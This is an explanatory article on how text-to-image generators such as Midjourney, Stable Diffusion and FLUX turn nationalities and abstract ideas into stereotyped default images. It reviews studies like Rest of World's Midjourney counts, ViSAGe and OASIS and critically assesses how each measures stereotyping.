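# How text-to-image generators turn nationality and other abstract ideas into stereotyped images

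## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what counts as a stereotype

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known generators include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, FLUX and the image tools inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The best began to approach the quality of photographs in 2022. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

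Nationalities and abstract ideas such as success or freedom have no definite look, unlike a red bicycle or a tabby cat. A generator still produces a picture when prompted with one of them, and often the same kind of picture each time. The default image is what a generator draws when the prompt names a group or idea and gives no further detail. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, asked three generators for "A photo of an Iranian person". The pictures overwhelmingly showed beards, turbans and religious dress, though the prompt mentioned none of these.

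### From captions to pictures

Training starts from pictures with captions. Developers used to rely on whatever text people had posted beside their photographs, but many now have a model write the captions. *Lens* (2026), a paper on a generator of the same name, reproduces the captioning instruction its developers used. The caption should describe the main objects, their colours and postures, how they relate to each other, and the background. If the image shows something well known, such as a landmark or a popular dish, the caption should include that knowledge. So the caption for a photograph of the Eiffel Tower names the tower, while the caption for a photograph of a flat in a Paris suburb probably just describes a flat. If that happens often enough, training would link words for a place mostly to the famous things there. This is a guess from the wording of the instruction, not a measured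 effect.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a fairly full account of the rest of the process for one current system. The team first discards corrupted files, duplicates, and pairs in which the caption and picture match poorly. To find the poor matches, a program turns each caption and picture into numbers and computes a similarity score from how close those numbers are.

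Developers then add random noise to a picture and train the model to predict that noise, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. A model that can predict the noise can also remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, a method called diffusion.

The prompt steers the removal of noise. A separate model, the encoder, turns the words into numbers, and at every step the image model combines those numbers with the half-formed picture. This moves the picture towards the kind of image that accompanied similar words in training. A setting called guidance strengthens this pull but usually makes the pictures less varied. Most systems work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. This shortcut comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) and greatly reduced the computing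 needed. The Qwen team's slower model takes 40 steps to make a picture, and its fast one takes 4.

Not every generator works this way. *LogicVal* (2026), a test of how well generators obey logical constraints, classes FLUX.1-dev as a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion. It classes OpenAI's GPT Image as autoregressive, which means that the model predicts each piece of the picture from the pieces before it. Google has not published enough about Gemini for anyone to classify it precisely. These differences matter little here, because all the documented designs depend on examples of which pictures go with which words.

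Diffusion starts from fresh random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A hundred requests for "a Nigerian person" could in principle yield a hundred quite different people. One part of later training does nothing to encourage this variety. The Qwen team refines its model with automatic scores, learned from human preferences, for qualities such as composition, lighting, lifelike skin and fit with the prompt. Each score it lists is given to a single result, so a generator that met every request for "a doctor" with nearly the same handsome picture could do very well on all of them.

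### The prompt that the user did not write

In commercial products, a language model often rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, a step known as prompt revision. In a harmless example from OpenAI's documentation, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style."

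Users' control over prompt rewriting depends on the product. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, rewriting is on by default for several versions of the Imagen 3 and 4 models. Programmers can switch it off, though Google warns that image quality may suffer. Microsoft offers no such switch for OpenAI's older DALL-E 3 on its Azure cloud service. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary users of web interfaces typically can neither disable rewriting nor see the revised text. They also traced some stereotyped pictures to rewriting.

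To train its prompt rewriter, the Qwen team took detailed image descriptions and had a language model strip out particulars such as lighting, texture and background until only a short, casual prompt remained. The rewriter was then trained to reconstruct the full description from the short prompt, so it learned to supply plausible details that a user left out.

### What the prompt leaves out

Linguists call a description underspecified when it leaves open details that must be settled to picture the scene. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) applies this idea to text-to-image generators. For example, "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet" leaves open what counts as breakfast or a pet, and both vary between cultures. "A man counting money in a car" involves particular banknotes, a licence plate and a steering wheel on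 the left or right, none of which the sentence mentions.

"A Nigerian person" is far more underspecified. The phrase fits well over 200 million people, including a banker in Lagos, a grandmother in Kano and a medical student in Enugu. A reader can understand it without choosing one of them, but a photorealistic picture has to show a particular face, outfit and place. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest partial workarounds, such as drawing a stick figure or showing the person from behind. They think it is more practical to return a set of varied pictures, which together can leave about as much open as the phrase does.

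When a prompt leaves a detail open, a model probably falls back on correlations in its training data. Underspecification explains why every picture contains details that nobody asked for, but not why the same details keep recurring. A generator could instead fill the gaps in proportion to how people actually live and dress, so that a hundred pictures of Nigerians would look roughly like a hundred real Nigerians.

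### Stereotypes as exaggerated differences

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group, or an image that expresses the belief, applied to members whether or not it fits them. The trait that becomes the stereotype is often not the most common one in the group.

*Stereotypes*, by the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), offers a better answer, building on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It argues that the type that comes to mind is the one that most distinguishes a group from a comparison group. A feature's distinctiveness is the share of the group that has it divided by the share of the comparison group that has it. The feature with the highest ratio comes to mind first, and people then overestimate how common it is. Americans think of Floridians as elderly, although only about 17% are, because old age most distinguishes Florida from the rest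 of the country. Likewise, people think of the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% are. Asked what hair colour the Irish have, people in effect answer the easier question of which hair colour sets the Irish apart.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how strong the effect can be. People in an imaginary country and everywhere else dress in one of three ways.

| Clothing | Per 1,000 people in the country | Per 1,000 people elsewhere | Ratio | Share in the stereotype |
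|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw hat and embroidered shirt | 40 | 2 | 20 | 46% |
| T-shirt and jeans | 600 | 600 | 1 | 35% |
| Office clothes | 360 | 398 | 0.9 | 19% |

The last column follows one of the formulas that Bordalo and colleagues propose, which multiplies each true share by its ratio and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The hat, which 4% of the people actually wear, is worn by nearly half of the people in the imagined country. The general version of the formula raises the ratio to an exponent that represents how strongly distinctiveness distorts memory. An exponent of zero means no distortion, and an exponent of two raises the hat's share to about 95%.

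Whether a trait is distinctive depends on the comparison group. If the same country is compared with a neighbour where 80 people in 1,000 wear the hat, the hat's ratio drops to one half and it is no longer distinctive. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in the laboratory by showing participants a group of everyday objects next to a comparison group, and changing only the comparison group for some of them. Participants' estimates of the unchanged group shifted towards whatever had become distinctive in it.

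On this account, a stereotype usually contains some truth because it grows from a real difference, and it can even be fairly accurate. One of the paper's examples, the belief that Swedes are blond, is true of most Swedes. But Bordalo and colleagues describe human memory, and none of their evidence concerns image models. They also grant that other things shape what people recall, including how often they have seen something. A generator might draw a straw hat because the hat is distinctive, or because photographers post many pictures of such hats. Their account is therefore more useful for recognising a stereotype in a generated picture than for explaining how it got there.

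Dehdashtian and colleagues measure stereotypes in generated pictures with a different comparison, subtracting the share of real people who have a trait from the share of pictures that show it. If 90 of 100 pictures of the imaginary country showed the straw hat and 4 percent of its people wore one, the excess would be 86 percentage points. The difference counts as a stereotype only if it is positive and people already associate the trait with the group. A generator that drew mostly female doctors would be biased, in their terms, but not stereotyped, because the stereotype is that doctors are men. The method needs two inputs that are not always easy to get: a list of candidate traits and the true share of people who have each one. The researchers had a language model draw up the list and took the shares from censuses and online sources, but few censuses record whether people wear hats.

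Under either method, a stereotype can be flattering. Bordalo and colleagues criticise an older sociological view, which treats stereotypes as false and derogatory, for leaving out flattering beliefs such as "Asians are good at math". Similarly, if a generator makes every French person slim and elegantly dressed, few French people will feel insulted, but the picture still assigns a person a look based on nationality. Whether it causes harm is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

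### Stock symbols, flattening and plain errors

People who object to a generated picture of a foreign country may be objecting to quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

A stock symbol is a widely recognised object, garment, place or scene that stands for a whole idea. Hutchinson and colleagues take an example from the French critic Roland Barthes, a photograph of a red chequered tablecloth and fresh produce that conveys Italianness. They add an older distinction between what a picture is *of* (here, a tablecloth) and what it is *about* (Italy). Putting that tablecloth on a restaurant menu, or a sombrero on a taco stand's sign, doesn't necessarily imply anything about how Italians or Mexicans live. The sombrero becomes a stereotype when a generator asked for "a Mexican person" repeatedly puts one on the person's head, because the picture then presents the symbol as a fact about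 people.

Flattening means showing a culture through a narrow set of features, whatever those features are. If a generator placed every Norwegian in the same grey room and the same grey jumper, it would leave out nearly everything about Norway, but the result would not be a stereotype, because nobody believes this of Norwegians. Urman and colleagues treat stereotyping as a subtype of flattening in which the narrow set consists of recognised clichés. This definition works well for the large batches of pictures or texts they study. It works less well for a single picture, because one image of a Mexican in a sombrero may express a stereotype without showing whether the generator's range is narrow.

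A plain error is a detail that is wrong about the world, such as a London taxi with its steering wheel on the left. Someone who knows the facts can correct it. Most stereotypes can't be corrected this way. Some Mexicans do wear sombreros, and a picture of a Mexican in a sombrero may be accurate in every detail, so a developer could remove every error from a generator's pictures of Mexico without making sombreros any less common in them.

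### Why nationality belongs with success and freedom

"Mexican" is an abstract word, even though Mexicans are visible, because nationality has no appearance. Nationality is a legal status, which a state grants and a passport records, and also an identity that people share through history, institutions and habit. Two citizens of one country may have nothing visible in common, and naturalising does not change how a person looks.

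Countries differ on average in faces, clothes, buildings and weather, and a generator that ignored this would make poor pictures. But these average differences are far from giving each country a single typical look. Nationality itself is invisible, so when a prompt gives nothing else, the generator has to show something visible to represent it. The same is true of abstract ideas such as "success" and "freedom". A man in a suit on top of a skyscraper represents success in much the same way that a chequered tablecloth represents Italy.

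Researchers can compare a generator's images of a nationality with real people of that nationality. They can ask, for example, whether it puts turbans on a larger share of Iranians than actually wear them. An abstract idea such as freedom has no population to compare with, so there is no true share for Dehdashtian and colleagues' subtraction to use. Researchers have to count other things, such as how many different scenes a generator uses for the idea.

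## Midjourney's pictures of six countries

On 7 July 2023, two weeks before the Barbie film came out, the American media company BuzzFeed published Midjourney pictures of what the doll would look like in every country. The German doll wore military-style clothing, the South Sudanese doll carried a gun, and the Lebanese doll stood on rubble, three years after an explosion wrecked much of Beirut. The dolls for Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines were blonde. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, counted 195 dolls, while other outlets counted 194.

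BuzzFeed warned in its introduction that the pictures "reveal biases and stereotypes that currently exist within AI models", as Koh reports in *A list of AI-generated Barbies from 'every country' gets blasted on Twitter*. Twitter users attacked the list anyway. BuzzFeed first replaced the South Sudanese picture, which "did not adhere to our editorial standards", according to a company statement in Middle East Eye's *Barbie*. It later took down the whole article.

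Some details were wrong. Twitter users pointed out that the Vietnamese doll's collar crossed in the direction that East Asians reserve for the dead, and the Kuwaiti doll wore men's clothes. The gun and the rubble are stereotypes, because they refer to South Sudan's civil war and the Beirut explosion but don't show what a typical woman there looks like. The Thai doll's blonde hair is harder to classify, because Barbie is usually blonde and the hair may have come from the doll's name rather than from anything Midjourney had learned about Thailand.

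The list also had only one picture per country, so readers could not tell whether Midjourney nearly always gave South Sudanese women guns or had done so only once.

### A hundred pictures at a time

For its own analysis, published that October, Rest of World took five generic subjects ("a person", "a woman", "a house", "a street" and "a plate of food") and adapted each to China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. The prompts included "an Indian person", "a house in Mexico" and "a plate of Nigerian food", and the street prompts named the capital city. Rest of World generated 100 pictures for each of the 30 combinations, or 3,000 in all, and some sets were almost completely uniform.

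| Prompt | Feature | Pictures out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian person | Man | 99 |
| An Indian person | Turban or similar headwear | 92 |
| A Mexican person | Sombrero or similar hat | 99 |
| An American person | US flag | 100 |
| An American person | Woman | 94 |
| A plate of American food | US flag | 84 |

Almost all the Indians looked over 60, with wrinkles and grey or white hair. Most wore prayer beads or similar jewellery and had a tilak, a forehead mark associated with Hinduism. Sangeeta Kamat, a professor who has worked on diversity in Indian higher education, thought many of them resembled a sadhu, a type of spiritual guru, but found the clothing excessive even for a sadhu. This stereotype leaves out women, young people, and the fifth of Indians who are not Hindu, including the 14% who are Muslim. At least two pictures had Native American feathered headdresses, presumably because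 English uses "Indian" for both peoples.

Pictures of Mexicans in sombreros leave out nearly everything Mexicans wear on an ordinary day. The hat also suggests the countryside and mariachi bands, although most Mexicans live in cities. Claudia Del Pozo, a consultant at a Mexican think tank, complained that such pictures turn a whole culture into a cartoon.

Flags appeared only in Midjourney's pictures of Americans. A flag identifies a country without describing its people, so it gives no false idea of how they dress, but it also leaves out how Americans differ from one another. Midjourney marked Indians and Mexicans by their clothes, which suggest something about how people live.

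Nigeria has more than 300 ethnic groups. Doyin Atewologun, who runs a leadership consultancy, told Rest of World that Tiv clothing has black-and-white stripes, for example, and that a red cap has a special meaning among the Igbo. Midjourney's Nigerians wore a generic mixture of head ties, short caps, big jewellery and red, yellow and orange cloth. This outfit belongs to no particular group, so the pictures don't show even traditional dress accurately. Very few included anything like a hijab, though about half of Nigerians are Muslim.

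The pictures of "a woman" were similarly uniform. Those for China, for example, had traditional robes and floral backdrops. Most of the women looked between 18 and 40, while the men in most countries looked over 60. The women also had lighter skin. Rest of World compared the pictures with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. For China, India, Indonesia and Mexico, the median skin tone in pictures of "a woman" was at least two levels lighter than in pictures of "a person".

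### Houses, streets and food

Midjourney drew Mexican houses as blocky and painted bright yellow, blue or coral, and some of its Indian houses looked more like temples. Most of the Nigerian houses had peeling paint, broken materials or other damage, which leaves out the country's well-kept homes. The American houses were gothic timber buildings that looked haunted, though few Americans live in houses like that.

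Midjourney mostly drew Indonesian houses with steep A-frame roofs and palm trees around them. Its pictures of streets in Jakarta, the capital, often had modern skyscrapers in the background, so it could evidently draw a modern Indonesian city, but the prompt "a house in Indonesia" didn't produce one. Almost every picture of a Beijing street had red paper lanterns, a stereotype that leaves out the ordinary roads and office blocks of a huge modern city. Pictures of New Delhi's streets commonly showed rubbish and visible air pollution.

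Midjourney showed Indian food on silver platters and most Chinese food with chopsticks. Indonesian food appeared almost exclusively on banana leaves, according to the article's summary reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Siu Yan Ho, who researches Chinese food culture, said the Chinese dishes looked more Southeast Asian, and that Chinese cooks rarely use the lemons and limes that garnished many of them. The chopsticks often came in threes, which is extremely inauspicious in China.

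### How far the counts can be trusted

Rest of World's journalists judged the pictures on their own. They left those with unclear gender out of the gender totals and offered readers the full archive, according to the project's entry on the Online Journalism Awards' *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes* page. Anybody who doubts a count can therefore redo it. The journalists also chose the countries by hand, used only English prompts and tested only Midjourney, without naming the version. This narrow focus was common at the time, and AlgorithmWatch complained in *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others, but all fail* that studies usually looked only at Midjourney. Researchers have since tested many newer models against longer lists of stereotypes.

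A more serious gap is that Rest of World did not measure how common each feature is in reality. This hardly matters for the strongest results, because about half of Indians are women and far fewer than 99 in 100 Mexicans wear sombreros. It matters more for weaker results, such as the covered heads of most of Midjourney's Indian women. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by The Quint, 61% of Indian women said they cover their heads outside the home, so the covered heads alone may not be an exaggeration. Similarly, New Delhi does have bad air, and people do eat Chinese food with chopsticks.

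### Cars, mansions and faces in other generators

Academics had already found similar pictures in other generators, all now long out of date. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E. They asked Stable Diffusion for photos of men of different nationalities with their cars. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition. "An Ethiopian man" often looked malnourished, and pictures of "an Iraqi man" could involve war.

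The researchers then tried to avoid the stereotype by changing the prompt. When they asked for an African man and his "fancy house", Stable Diffusion still drew a simple hut or a broken structure, and "mansion" worked no better. When they described the man as "wealthy", it drew him in a suit but with the same kind of house. A Google image search for "African man and his mansion" found a man in opulent African clothing in front of an ornate house, so the web did contain suitable photographs.

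These corrective prompts make it harder to blame the user for being vague, and Rest of World's experiment had nothing like them. But Bianchi and colleagues set out to present striking examples, and for nationality they typically show two randomly chosen pictures per prompt. That is enough to show that such pictures were easy to get, but not how often they appeared.

The researchers did measure what Stable Diffusion drew when the prompt named no place. They made 100 pictures each of various household objects, then compared them with pictures of the same objects "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". By similarity score, 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens were closest to the North American versions, so a user would generally have to name another region to get its doors or kitchens.

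Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, found the same default for people. They used a later version of Stable Diffusion to generate 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts, covering 27 countries. To compare two prompts, they averaged the similarity scores of all 2,500 possible pairs of pictures, one from each prompt. Pictures of "a person" with no country named scored 0.77 against pictures of people from the United States and 0.31 against pictures of people from Papua New Guinea.

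They also measured how much the 50 pictures for a single prompt differed from each other. The variance was between 0.10 and 0.12 for the United States, Britain, Germany and three other rich countries, but below 0.01 for Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. This is direct evidence of flattening, mainly of poorer countries. It is compatible with Rest of World's hundred American flags, because a hundred quite different faces can all appear beside the same flag.

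The scores come from a model called CLIP, which has known biases. If CLIP is poor at telling Ethiopian faces apart, the scores would show less variety than a person would see. Ghosh and Caliskan also rated similarities by eye, and their ratings agreed closely with the scores. However, they were comparing pictures from different prompts, so their ratings don't show how varied the pictures of Ethiopians were.

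The researchers came across the study's other main finding by accident, when Stable Diffusion's safety filter kept blacking out pictures of women from certain countries. They ran the pictures through a detector of sexual content, which gave women from Venezuela an average "sexy" score of 0.77 and women from Britain 0.16. They describe a pattern affecting Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women. The scores clearly support this for Colombia, Venezuela, Peru and Mexico, where the "sexy" score exceeded the "neutral" one. But Egyptian women scored lower (0.28) than American women (0.32), and women from Ethiopia and Japan scored lower than British women, so the title's "women of color" is too broad.

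### Folk dress and old photographs

Two later studies also tested Midjourney. In *The Paprika-Effect*, an article in the design journal *Disegno*, Keszeg (2025) tested version 7 on 20 European countries, including Turkey and Russia. Keszeg asked for a female and a male model from each country, each in folk dress and in contemporary dress, for a total of 80 pictures. The folk-dress prompts changed the faces as well as the clothes. Hungarians in folk dress had what Keszeg calls generalised Slavic features, although Hungarian is not a Slavic language, and Romanians had features from an "orientalised or far-eastern imaginary". In contemporary dress the Hungarians looked much like models in Western fashion photographs, while Czechs and Austrians looked Western in both kinds of dress.

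If this is right, mentioning tradition can bring out a stereotype that the country's name alone would not. The evidence is thin, because each country had only two folk-dress pictures and Keszeg alone judged which features looked Slavic, a judgement that itself relies on a generalisation about faces. Keszeg presents the study as exploratory, a source of hypotheses for others to test.

Midjourney can also write descriptions of pictures. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *'We can see a savage'*, gave version 6 of the program 100 archival photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions at which Western organisers put colonised people on display. They collected 3,839 captions and counted harmful features in 2,000 of them. About 42% reduced people to generic types, with words such as "tribal" and "traditional", and about 55% erased or misidentified their culture. The captions described people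 as animals, objects or something else not human in 11% of cases.

Many of Midjourney's captions included things that were not in the photographs. They mentioned coconuts and palm trees for people Midjourney identified as Hawaiian, and described supposed Aboriginal Australians as throwing boomerangs and Africans as wearing loincloths, often in a savannah. These are stock symbols like the sombrero, but here Midjourney was captioning a photograph of a particular person, so it did not need to invent missing details.

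The percentages call for some caution because the categories are broad, the researchers acknowledge that assigning them is subjective, and they had no comparison set of ordinary portraits. Exhibitors also staged these scenes to make people look primitive, so a caption that mentions a primitive village may partly describe the staging. The invented objects, such as a coconut that isn't in the picture, are better evidence because staging cannot explain them.

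Such captions could also affect future pictures, because a generator trained on them would learn to connect words such as "tribal" with Africans in general. Midjourney did not answer Rest of World's questions about its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it trains on captions like these.

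## Testing generated images against lists of national stereotypes

Rest of World's counts don't show whether Midjourney drew stereotypes more often than other eye-catching things. In a stricter test, researchers list the stereotypes in advance, then check every picture for each item on the list and for items that nobody particularly associates with the group.

Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, did this for 135 national groups. The name is short for Visual Stereotypes Around the Globe.

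### Which stereotypes a picture can show

The researchers started from SeeGULL, a collection of nearly 7,000 written stereotypes that some of them had built earlier with the help of generative models. Each entry pairs a group with an attribute, such as Mexicans with sombreros or Japanese people with politeness.

Some attributes, such as politeness, are hard to see in a portrait, so the team first identified those that a picture can show. Three annotators rated each of SeeGULL's 1,994 different attributes, and the team kept only the 385 that all three considered visible. These include "sombrero", but also "poor" and "fashionable", which a viewer has to infer from clothes or surroundings. The number of visible stereotypes varies widely between groups. Australians have 63 and Mexicans 46, but about 30 groups, including the Swiss and Canadians, have only one.

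Next, the team generated 15 pictures of each group with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using plain prompts such as "a photo of" a person of that nationality. Annotators saw each picture beside the group's stereotypical attributes, mixed with an equal number of visible attributes picked at random from the rest of the list. They ticked the attributes they could see and drew a box around the evidence. The team didn't tell them which group the picture was meant to show, so they couldn't tick "sombrero" just because the prompt contained "Mexican".

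The researchers scored each group by the share of times annotators ticked its stereotypes when shown them, and did the same for the random attributes. On average, a stereotype was three times as likely to appear as a random attribute.

The ratio varies widely around this average. It is 27 to 1 for Nigerians, one of the highest, and about 2 to 1 for Mexicans. Yet stereotypes appeared in only 8% of checks for Nigerians, compared with 20% for Mexicans. The Nigerian ratio is so high because the random attributes hardly ever appeared. In 18 of the 105 groups with a published ratio, random attributes were more common than stereotypes. For Spaniards, random attributes appeared in 14% of checks and stereotypes in 2%.

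### Who decides what counts

These results depend on the quality of the list. Sudanese people have the highest stereotype rate of any group, 38%. Their listed stereotypes include "dark", "thin", "skinny" and "underweight", so one slim figure can count three times. Dark skin is also common in Sudan, so an accurate picture of a Sudanese person would often count as stereotyped.

The list also includes Nepalis twice, as "Nepali" and "Nepal". Stereotypes appeared in 32% of checks for "Nepali" and 3% for "Nepal". SeeGULL probably attaches different attributes to the two names. If so, the tenfold difference is due more to the list than to the pictures of Nepalis.

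A short list can make a generator look better than it is. *SoS* (2026), a study of prompts in different languages, found that FLUX's pictures from Chinese prompts covered 62% of SeeGULL's visible Chinese stereotypes, while its pictures from Finnish prompts covered none of the Finnish ones. But SeeGULL lists only one visible stereotype for Finns, "sauna", so it misses the flattening in the pictures from Finnish prompts. The models often produced snowy forests, and Stable Diffusion put trees in over 68% of its pictures.

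All of ViSAGe's annotators lived in the United States, though they identified with various nationalities. Jha and colleagues recommend that future work involve the communities concerned. Communities may differ on how much a stereotype matters. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss evaluators accepted that pictures of Switzerland were stereotyped but pointed out that the country promotes the same idealised image to attract tourists. Ugandan evaluators thought the stereotypes in pictures of Uganda could harm tourism.

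ViSAGe's offensiveness score is higher for people from Africa, South America and South East Asia. The score combines how often a stereotype appeared with an existing SeeGULL rating of how offensive the attribute is. It therefore reflects opinions about words like "poor", and nobody rated how offensive the pictures themselves were.

### Stereotypical pull

The second half of ViSAGe tests whether a group's default images resemble its stereotype, and whether a user can avoid that by prompting for something else. Jha and colleagues call the tendency toward the stereotype "stereotypical pull". They generated three sets of images for each group. The prompts for the first set named only the nationality, those for the second added a listed stereotype ("a poor Bangladeshi person"), and those for the third added an attribute that isn't a stereotype of the group ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). They then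 used CLIP to score the similarity between the sets, with 1 as the highest possible score.

For Nigerians, the default pictures had a similarity score of 0.935 with the stereotypical set and 0.902 with the non-stereotypical set, a difference of 0.033. Overall, the default pictures were closer to the stereotypical set for 121 of the 135 groups. Japanese people, Swedes and Moroccans were among the exceptions.

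The researchers also measured how similar the stereotypical and non-stereotypical sets were to each other. The score should be low if the added words change the images a lot. It was 0.76 for Swedes and 0.79 for Australians, but 0.89 for Nigerians and 0.96 for South Sudanese. Scores were generally higher in the global South, the poorer regions of Africa, Asia and Latin America. For example, the pictures of poor and rich Bangladeshis looked much alike, whereas those of poor and rich Swiss people were easy to tell apart.

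Jha and colleagues' numbers support the claim that extra words in a prompt change pictures of people from the global South less. This differs slightly from their own conclusion that the pull toward stereotypes is stronger for the global South. If pull means how much closer the default picture is to the stereotype, the gap is 0.131 for Canadians, four times the Nigerian gap, and only 0.002 for North Koreans. The finding about extra words is closer to what Bianchi and colleagues saw when they asked for a wealthy African man's house and still got a hut.

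Real differences in how common attributes are could also explain some of the pull. A random attribute such as blonde hair is rare among real Nigerians, so even a generator that drew Nigerians in realistic proportions would produce default pictures that differ from pictures of blonde Nigerians.

Checking directly whether the requested attribute appears in the image avoids this problem. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. One prompt is neutral, such as "A person sprinting on a track field", one adds the stereotypical attribute (here, a Black person), and one adds its opposite (a white person). They generated three images per prompt with Qwen-Image and had another model judge what each image showed.

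In scenes where all three pictures from neutral prompts showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for the opposite, it drew the stereotype 31% of the time. Asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man every time.

This is good evidence that pull exists, and it doesn't depend on similarity scores. But most of the scenes concern profession, race or gender, and only 35 concern nationality. The judging models usually failed to identify the intended nationality from the pictures of those 35.

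### What similarity scores reward

CLIP was trained on pictures and captions from the web, much as generators were. If it associates Indonesia with elephants and temples, it may give a stereotyped picture of the country a high score.

Indonesians play a version of rock-paper-scissors called elephant, ant, man. In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) found that CLIP gave a higher score to a picture with actual elephants in it than to a more faithful picture of the game.

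They also recruited people from 11 countries to rate how well pictures showed activities such as dining, greeting and dancing in their own country. CLIP's scores for how well a picture matches its prompt barely correlated with these ratings. Three similar automatic scores did little better, with correlations between -0.08 and 0.15. Human raters agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.58, so no automatic score could be expected to reach a correlation close to 1.

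*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found a similar split when it had models edit a picture five times in a row to make it represent a particular country. CLIP's scores stayed level or rose slightly, while ratings by people from that country fell sharply.

Both studies tested how CLIP matches pictures to words, whereas ViSAGe used it to match pictures to other pictures. The two studies' results are a reason to be careful with gaps as small as 0.033, though they don't refute ViSAGe's figure of 121 out of 135.

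### Subtracting what is true

OASIS, the set of tests by Dehdashtian and colleagues, avoids counting accurate depictions, such as a dark-skinned Sudanese person, as stereotypes. It subtracts an attribute's real share of the population from its share of the generated images, so an accurate generator scores zero however common the attribute is. Older measures of bias often treat an even split as fair. By that standard, half of the Iranians in generated images should wear turbans, though only about 0.2% of real Iranians do.

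The researchers also criticise ViSAGe's ratio. They wrongly describe it as comparing a group with the general population, when it compares two kinds of attribute within pictures of the same group. But they are right that the ratio doesn't take into account how people really look.

Three models, the oldest of which is Stable Diffusion 2, each generated 2,000 pictures per nationality. CLIP was used to identify which attributes each picture showed.

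| Group and attribute | Real share used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, man | 50% | 98% | 99.8% | 84% |
| Iranian, turban | 0.2% | 27% | 69% | 38% |
| Iranian, beard | 34% | 97% | 99.7% | 84% |
| Mexican, man | 48% | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Mexican, moustache | 25% (assumed) | 78% | 34% | 85% |
| Mexican, sombrero | 50% (assumed) | 57% | 18% | 59% |
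| Indian, tilak or bindi | 50% (assumed) | 62% | 59% | 87% |

Dehdashtian and colleagues conclude that the newer models generally have lower stereotype scores, though the scores are still high. The improvement is less consistent than that suggests. Stable Diffusion 3 drew far fewer moustaches and sombreros on Mexicans than its predecessor did, but more than twice as many turbans on Iranians. FLUX.1 drew as many Mexican women as men, but it was the worst of the three models for moustaches and sombreros.

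Some of these numbers can't be right. If half of FLUX.1's images of Mexicans show women and 85% show people with moustaches, then at least a third show women with moustaches. CLIP must have misclassified either gender or moustaches in many of them. It identified moustaches correctly 95% of the time when the researchers tested it on photographs of celebrities, but it may be less accurate on generated images of Mexicans.

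The assumed shares are a bigger problem. The researchers had no figures for sombreros, so they treated wearing one as a free choice and gave it a 50% chance. Under that assumption, a generator can show half of all Mexicans in sombreros without being counted as stereotyping, and Stable Diffusion 3 gets a perfect score of zero. If the true share were 1%, its score would be 17 and FLUX.1's would be 58. The method works well for turbans and gender, where good figures exist, but badly for many of the clothes that people complain about.

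OASIS measures variety separately, because otherwise a generator could pass by repeatedly drawing the same man and the same woman when asked for a doctor. The method uses CLIP to turn two descriptions, such as "wearing a turban" and "not wearing a turban", into numbers, and takes the difference between them as a direction. It then finds the main ways in which the generated pictures differ and measures how closely these line up with that direction, giving more weight to the larger differences. A high score means the pictures vary a lot in that attribute.

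Stable Diffusion 3 tended to score low on variety for all three nationalities, even though it had reduced some stereotypes. FLUX.1's pictures varied more in hats and turbans but less in beards and moustaches.

A smaller test combined nationality with a job. Stable Diffusion 3 drew men in 78% of its images for the prompt "a doctor", 98% for "Indian doctor" and 100% for "Iranian doctor". The researchers suspect that its developers had balanced the training data for doctors after public criticism. If so, the fix didn't extend to prompts that named a nationality, and nobody could balance the data for every combination of nationality and job.

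The researchers also used the model's first step in making a picture to estimate what the finished picture would look like. For an Iranian person, the estimate showed a beard and turban even in some cases where the finished picture had neither. FLUX.1's early estimates for Mexicans included a faint sombrero. A model can therefore keep a strong association while showing it less often in its final pictures.

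### Models from 2025 and 2026

Stereotyping has not reliably decreased as image quality has improved. Newer models are much better at including what a prompt specifies, but this is a different skill from choosing sensible details that the prompt leaves out.

Malakouti and colleagues tested six models on 576 activities in 16 countries, with prompts that named the activity and the country. To measure exaggeration, they had a language model list stereotypes of each country. A program then scored how strongly each stereotype appeared in a generated picture and subtracted the average score for real photographs of the same activity. The picture's exaggeration score was the largest of these differences.

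Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025, showed more of the expected details than any other model. It also tied with the much older DALL-E 3 for the most exaggeration, at 0.10 for five rich Western countries and 0.12 for eleven countries in the global South. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 exaggerated less, at 0.06 and 0.07. All six models exaggerated more for the global South, although the gap was sometimes tiny.

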